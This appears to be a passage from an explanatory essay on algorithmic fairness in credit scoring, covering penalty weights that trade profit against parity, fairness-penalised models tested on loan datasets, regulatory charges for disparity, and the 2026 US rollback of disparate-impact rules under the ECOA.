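The doctor's welfare-maximising rule treats every patient in group 1 who needs it and none of those in group 0. An untreated patient from group 0 could reasonably complain that someone with the same condition got treatment because they belonged to group 1. Making φ more concave does not help this patient, since the groups' utilities are already equal. The patient objects to a decision based on group membership, and a planner who gives that objection any weight needs a term for it in the objective. Kasy, who prefers the welfare approach, acknowledges the related view that inequality due to discrimination is less legitimate than other inequality. But treating everyone in group 0 would harm four people for each one it helped.

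Utilities are also hard to measure. Kasy lists the decisions involved, starting with whose welfare counts and whether it means income, health, opportunities or satisfied preferences. Small changes in these choices can reverse a decision. Suppose one person has a utility of 1 and would gain 0.5 from a place, and another has 2 and would gain 0.9. With α = 1, welfare is the sum of logarithms, so the first person adds ln(1.5/1) = 0.41, the second adds ln(2.9/2) = 0.37, and the place goes to the first. Adding 1 to both people's starting utility leaves their gains unchanged, but their contributions become 0.22 and 0.26, so the place goes to the second. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of shift whenever utilities aren't positive, because alpha fairness is undefined there. A gap in treatment rates doesn't depend on where the utility scale starts.

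Biased measurements are another reason to include an explicit parity term. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) simulates an employer whose information understates the quality of minority candidates. With moderate bias and 20 places, the unconstrained employer would hire 10 more people from the majority than from the minority. Requiring equal expected numbers of hires from each group lowered utility by less than 6%, even when utility was measured with the biased information. Rambachan and colleagues would correct the predictions instead, but that requires knowing the size of the bias.

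Finally, outsiders can check parity more easily than welfare. An auditor can calculate a gap in treatment rates from a list of decisions and group memberships. American regulators and courts often treat a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a sign of discrimination, and the doctor's rule, with a rate of zero for group 0, would fail that test. Checking equalised odds is harder, because the auditor has to find out which untreated patients needed treatment. A welfare audit is harder still. In Kasy and Abebe's guide to auditing, the auditor chooses outcomes and a welfare measure, then estimates how the decision affects each kind of person, which takes an experiment or something close to one. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, point out that algorithms let regulators set rules for a stage between design and outcomes, and check compliance before or after deployment.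 A regulator could test a lender's model for a gap in approvals before anyone applied for a loan, but would have to wait to learn whether the loans helped borrowers.

A planner who accepts both sides of the argument can use a concave φ and also subtract a penalty for the gap in treatment rates. With welfare measured in the units of the table above, the doctor's rule changes only when λ exceeds 0.3, however much the planner dislikes inequality. Above 0.3, an inequality-averse planner tosses a coin for each patient, which removes every gap between the groups but gives half the patients the wrong decision.

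## Consumer credit: who sets the weight, the lender or the regulator

Unlike the doctor in the last example, who weighed welfare against parity on behalf of both groups, a lender has interests of its own. It mainly wants borrowers who repay, and it may care about a gap in approvals only because customers, staff or the law make a wide gap expensive. The weight λ can therefore represent either the lender's own values or a charge that others impose.

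### A penalty on scores instead of decisions

Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, present a credit-risk model for lenders who choose λ themselves. Many lenders prefer logistic regression because its weights show how each feature affects an applicant's score. The new model, findr, adds a neural network to the regression to pick up patterns that simple weights miss. Before adding the two scores, it removes from the network's output everything the regression could have expressed, so the regression's weights keep their meaning. Training both parts together means

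minimise average log loss + λ × [W(younger, older | repaid) + W(younger, older | defaulted)]

The average log loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, divided by the number of borrowers. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predicted probabilities of default. For groups of equal size, it is the average absolute difference between probabilities of the same rank in each group. If three older borrowers have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 and three younger ones have 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, W is (0 + 0.10 + 0.20)/3 = 0.10. Measuring W separately for borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted makes the penalty a version of equalised odds.

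The penalty applies to scores because lenders often move their cut-offs, for example when they have less money to lend. Separate cut-offs for each group, or a surrogate loss that approximates decisions at one cut-off, may leave a gap when the cut-off moves. W is the average size of the gap between the shares of each group above a cut-off, taken over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. In the earlier case, where every man scored 0.3 and the women scored 0.6 or 0, W is 0.3, although the prejudice remover's penalty was zero.

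An average over all cut-offs also includes many that no lender would use. In one of the researchers' datasets only 4% of borrowers default, so the useful cut-offs probably lie in a narrow range of low scores. If the groups' approval rates differed by 40 percentage points at every cut-off between 0.05 and 0.10 and were equal at all others, W would be 0.02. Medina-Olivares and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance guarantees nothing about a particular cut-off.

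To judge each model's trade-off, they construct a reference frontier. They start with an estimate of each applicant's risk, then search for the scores that lose the least accuracy at each level of W. The search can give any applicant any score, and it calculates W from who actually defaulted, so the frontier may use information that no lender has when it decides. The frontier of Wilms and Heitz, by contrast, consists of usable rules. On real data, the risk estimates come from an unpenalised model, so a model that predicted defaults better would still appear to lose accuracy.

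### The same λ on eight loan portfolios

The researchers tested findr on eight public datasets, comparing borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random defaulter above a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Borrowers or loans | Default rate | Aged 25 or under | AUC at λ = 0 | AUC at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
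| South German Credit | 1,000 | 30% | 19% | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| Thomas | 1,225 | 26% | 8% | 0.597 | 0.600 |
| MyHome | 7,000 | 40% | 7% | 0.616 | 0.611 |
| Taiwan | 30,000 | 22% | 13% | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| UK Credit | 30,000 | 4% | 20% | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| PAKDD 2010 | 50,000 | 26% | 11% | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 7% | 2% | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| Vehicle loans | 233,154 | 22% | 23% | 0.641 | 0.611 |

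A weight of λ = 0.1 hardly affects the AUC on most of these portfolios but lowers it by three points on the vehicle loans. With the same penalty, an ordinary neural network's AUC on those loans fell from 0.638 to exactly 0.500. Its average squared error was 0.170, which is what a lender would get by giving every applicant the average default rate. Berk and colleagues' models also converged to a constant prediction, but only as λ became large. At λ = 1, findr's AUC fell to 0.513 on the vehicle loans and 0.665 on the Taiwanese data. A bank would have to choose λ separately for each product.

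On the PAKDD data, the penalty lowered findr's average squared error from 0.211 to 0.203 by pulling its scores towards the average. Both versions of the model did worse on this measure than predicting 26% for everybody, which would give an error of about 0.193.

The results for the two smallest datasets are weak evidence about parity. The Thomas test set has about 245 people, about 19 of them aged 25 or under. If they default at the usual rate, the distance between young and older defaulters depends on about five young people.

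A higher λ can also make refusals harder to explain. In a simulation with complicated patterns of risk, Medina-Olivares and colleagues checked how often a change that should raise an applicant's risk, according to the regression's weights, lowered the full score. For the worst feature, this rose from 4% of cases at λ = 0 to 42% at λ = 1. Even without a penalty, the regression accounts for only about half of the variation in scores on the Taiwanese data, compared with 98% on the Thomas data.

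### Reducing the gap without a penalty

A lender can also narrow the gap without choosing a λ. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tried three methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe:

- Reweighing gives some records more influence in training, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data.
- Reject-option adjustment changes decisions close to the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group.
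- Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess people's group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first to make this difficult.

The first two are not penalties. The third comes close, because the second model's success counts against the first.

A logistic regression that left out sensitive traits had an AUC of 0.734, and the marginalised group's rate of favourable decisions was 0.67 times the other group's. A neural network had a higher AUC (0.792) but a lower ratio (0.58). Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. That seems right for this lender, but the AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers. A bank would also need to know how much money it loses on the extra loans it makes.

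### When a regulator charges for the gap

If lenders would choose a λ of zero, a regulator can charge them for disparity. Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, study an institution that maximises

E[DY] − λg(Δ)

Here D is 1 for each person the institution selects, Y is what the institution gains or loses by selecting that person, and Δ is the absolute gap in selection rates. The function g sets how the charge grows with the gap. The formula has the same form as the penalised objective introduced at the start, but the first term is now the institution's profit, and λ reflects what the institution must pay for the gap instead of a moral judgement.

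Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. It expects to earn $200 on a good borrower, lose $100 on a borderline one and lose $200 on a bad one. (The proportions come from an example by Montaseri and Gohari.)

| Group | Good | Borderline | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Without a charge, the lender approves the 100 good borrowers and earns $20,000, with a gap of 20 percentage points. The cheapest way to narrow the gap is to approve borderline applicants from B, at $100 per point. Once the ten borderline applicants have loans, each further point requires either lending to a bad borrower in B or refusing a good one in A, and both lower profit by $200. If the regulator charges a fixed amount per point, the lender therefore responds as follows:

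| Charge per percentage point | Gap | Profit before the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | 20 | $20,000 |
| $100 to $200 | 10 | $19,000 |
| Above $200 | 0 | $17,000 |

A charge of $90 per point would raise $1,800 and change no decisions. With a charge above $200, the lender could reach parity by refusing ten good borrowers in A, which helps nobody in B. A regulator who wanted more lending to B would need a separate rule against such levelling down.

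Montaseri and Gohari prove two general conditions. The charge changes the institution's behaviour only if

λ × (slope of g at the current gap) > the smallest value of p(c)|y|

where p(c) is a group's share of the population and |y| is what the institution loses by reversing its decision about one person. The minimum covers every profitable person it could refuse in A and every unprofitable one it could accept in B. For full parity to be among the institution's best choices, λ times the slope of g at a gap of zero has to be at least as large as p(c)|y| for the most expensive change that parity requires.

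As with the detention thresholds, a group's share of the applicants matters because each decision changes a smaller group's rate by more. If A had 180 applicants and B had 20, in the same proportions, approving one borderline applicant from B would narrow the gap by five points, so a charge above $20 per point would change the lender's decision.

The slope of the charge matters because the lender compares the profit it loses by closing the gap by one more point with the reduction in the charge. Suppose the lender loses $100 in profit for each point it closes, and the charge is $5 times the square of the gap in points. At a gap of 20, closing one point saves $195, so the lender approves borderline applicants until the gap is 10. Another lender with the same kinds of applicant but a gap of 8 would save only $75 by closing a point, so it changes nothing. The slope is zero at parity, so neither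 lender closes the gap completely, as with the clinic's squared penalty. The same is true if the regulator doesn't charge for small gaps.

A flat fine for having any gap does not meet these conditions. The lender in the example would pay the fine unless it exceeded $3,000, the profit the lender would lose by reaching parity.

Under the first condition, small penalties have no effect only because people are sorted into a few types. Montaseri and Gohari tested their results on about 21,000 law students, counting a student as qualified if their average grade was at least 3.0. Grades come in steps of 0.1, so the closest students are 0.05 from the dividing line. About 16% of the students were not white, so by the formula a penalty proportional to the gap starts to change decisions at a λ of about 0.008. With finer grades, some students would be closer to the line, and a smaller penalty would change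 a few decisions. Lenders with detailed risk scores are in this position, so it is useful for them to know how many applicants are close to the line.

### What happens to borrowers later

A loan can change whether someone is a good borrower next time. Montaseri and Gohari model this by letting each person's next qualification level depend on their current one and on the institution's decision, but not on their group. If people can move from any level to any other, the groups eventually become identical without a fairness penalty, but with one the gap between them can persist and even grow.

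Suppose a borderline applicant has a 50% chance of becoming a good borrower by next year if the lender refuses them, but only a 20% chance if they get a loan, because they struggle with the debt. At a charge of $150 per point, the lender approves the ten borderline applicants in B and refuses the ten in A. Five of those in A become good borrowers, compared with two in B. The charge halves this year's gap in approvals but adds three points to next year's gap in good borrowers.

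This happens because the loan harms the person who gets it. If people move at most one level at a time, and selection never makes improvement less likely or decline more likely, the population stops changing only when the groups are equal. The groups converged in all 100 simulations of this kind. When Montaseri and Gohari instead drew the chances of moving between levels at random, with λ = 0.03, the gap in selection ended wider than it began in 7 of 20 simulations. At λ = 0.05 the law school started at parity, but gaps could still open later as the students' qualifications changed.

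These results are stronger evidence against lending to people who can't repay than against penalising disparity. The finding that the gap closes without a penalty assumes that equally qualified people have the same prospects whatever their group. If families in group B have less wealth to fall back on, the gap may not close by itself, and the model doesn't show what a penalty would do in that case.

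### Disparate impact as a rough price

No American statute sets a penalty weight λ for lenders, but discrimination law has worked somewhat like a penalty on disparity. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally covered sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other traits in 1976. A lender commits disparate treatment if it treats applicants differently because of such a trait. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that is neutral on its face harms one group more than another, whatever the lender intended. The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims in 1971, in the employment case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, applied the same "effects test" to credit.

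A disparate-impact case usually has three stages. The plaintiff shows that a policy has a disproportionate effect, and the lender then shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another policy that would meet the same need with a smaller gap between groups.

The chance of losing such a case gives lenders a reason to narrow the gap, but the price is much less regular than a fine per percentage point. Small gaps rarely lead to a lawsuit, and a lender with a strong business justification may owe nothing for a large one. Suppose a lender can choose among three scoring models:

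| Model | Annual profit | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|
| First | $20.0 million | 20 points |
| Second | $19.9 million | 12 points |
| Third | $17.0 million | 0 |

The second model is a plausible less discriminatory alternative to the first, because it serves the business almost as well. A lender that switches to it acts as though removing one point of disparity were worth at least $12,500. The third model would lose another $2.9 million, about $242,000 for each further point removed, and the law is unlikely to require that. If the law is read strictly, so that an alternative must serve the business equally well, even the second model might not qualify. The lender's duty would then resemble a tiny λ, which affects only the choice between equally profitable models.

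Lenders can look for alternatives by training a model at several values of the penalty weight λ. On six of the eight datasets, findr's AUC at λ = 0.1 was no more than 0.001 below its unpenalised level. Those models would be good candidates if they also narrowed the gap between groups enough to matter.

### Race in training as disparate treatment

Calculating the penalty requires knowing which group each past borrower belonged to. Setting separate cut-offs by race is the clearest case of disparate treatment, and Alcarva's reject-option adjustment would be another if a lender applied it by race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes in its April 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that directly considering a prohibited trait when evaluating an application would typically count as disparate treatment.

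A penalised model can avoid this by using race only in training. Two applicants with the same record then get the same score, but the lender still chose the model's weights partly because of their effect on racial groups. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, from August 2026, quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's view that employers who make decisions because of racial outcomes are themselves discriminating. Menon and Williamson's person-by-person thresholds give this argument some support because they depend on how typical a record is of one group, so a critic could say that the lender is using race by proxy.

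Defenders can reply that lenders can only find a less discriminatory alternative by checking how policies affect different groups, and that choosing a neutral policy with a smaller disparity between groups denies nobody a loan because of their race. This reply is more convincing when a lender compares finished models than when race enters the training loss, though both methods can produce the same model.

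The findr experiments involve age, which the law treats more leniently than race. The ECOA lets lenders use a statistically sound scoring system that considers age.

Lenders that have no data on race often have to infer it from surnames and addresses. The FTC objects that this method has high error rates for racial minorities. Errors also weaken a penalty on the gap between groups, because they make the gap look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the lender randomly misclassifies a tenth of each, a 20-point gap is measured as 16 points.

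The European Union's AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, so the training data pose less of a legal problem there. But Medina-Olivares and colleagues note that neither European nor American rules generally prescribe a mathematical measure of fairness. A European lender still has to choose both the measure and λ.

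### The federal retreat of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final rule unchanged in substance on 22 April 2026. The rule deletes the effects test and adds a statement that the ECOA does not recognise it. It took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

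The rule also restricts lenders who want to favour a group openly. Special purpose credit programmes had let them offer loans to people who would otherwise probably not get them, including people of a particular race or sex. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. A third change narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, so that it covers only statements of an intention to discriminate.

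Other agencies have followed. On 12 June, the Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the act covers only intentional discrimination. On 7 August the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind. The commissioners voted 2–0. The FTC also agreed to relax some obligations it had imposed in earlier cases against car dealers. It will continue to bring disparate-treatment cases.

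On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued the CFPB over all three changes (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported that by 3 September, California's legislature had passed a bill that would let the state step up its enforcement. The bill then went to the governor to sign or veto.

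### Arguments over the change

The legal dispute is about the wording of the ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits. The CFPB contrasts this with employment laws that ban practices which "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and with the Fair Housing Act, which forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. It concludes that Congress covered effects in those laws but not in the ECOA. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that invited courts to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. They also point out that regulators read the act that way for almost fifty years.

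They also point out that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending lacks such wording, yet the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to it in 2015. The CFPB answers that other parts of that act contain the wording and the ECOA has nothing comparable. This narrows the dispute, because under the 2015 decision the clause itself need not mention effects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether disparate impact applies under the ECOA, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

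The policy dispute is mainly about how heavily the law penalised unequal outcomes, which neither side has measured. The FTC argues that nearly every policy affects some group more than another and that the business-necessity defence gives little protection in practice, so firms can be safe only by balancing their outcomes by race. In Montaseri and Gohari's terms, this would be a penalty large enough to force full parity. If the defence works, the penalty is small and mostly makes lenders look for models that are about as profitable and less unequal. Opponents told the CFPB that it had given no examples of lenders using protected traits to avoid liability. The FTC's main evidence is commentary by critics of disparate-impact doctrine, including one who reports that many employers act as though the defence did not exist.

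Opponents also argue that intent is hard to prove, especially when a lender uses a complex model. A lender can train a model without intending to discriminate and still refuse many creditworthy applicants from one group for no good reason. The FTC replies that judges have long experience of detecting false excuses, but that experience does not help when the lender had no discriminatory motive.

Some opponents add that lending more to one group takes nothing from another, because credit, unlike college admissions, doesn't have a fixed number of places. This is true if the lender responds by finding better models or approving more people. But the lender in the example above could also close the last ten points of its gap by turning away good borrowers in group A.

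Supporters of the change expect it to save money and encourage new products. The CFPB says lenders could save on testing models, documenting business needs and evaluating alternative lending strategies, but that it has no data to estimate how much. It accepts that some consumers may face more refusals or higher prices. It can't estimate these effects either, but expects both to be limited because other laws still apply. A consumer group objected that the CFPB could not promise lenders savings while assuring borrowers that little would change. The CFPB replied that the rule permits savings without guaranteeing them, and that lenders would save on examinations in any case.

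The effect probably depends on the type of loan. A mortgage lender still has to defend its models under the Fair Housing Act, so it has a reason to keep looking for less discriminatory alternatives. For credit cards and car loans, the remaining pressure comes mostly from state law and private lawsuits under the ECOA, if courts still allow them. A lender that has already found an equally profitable model with a smaller gap gains nothing by going back to the old one, but it has less reason to search for such a model the next time it replaces its own.
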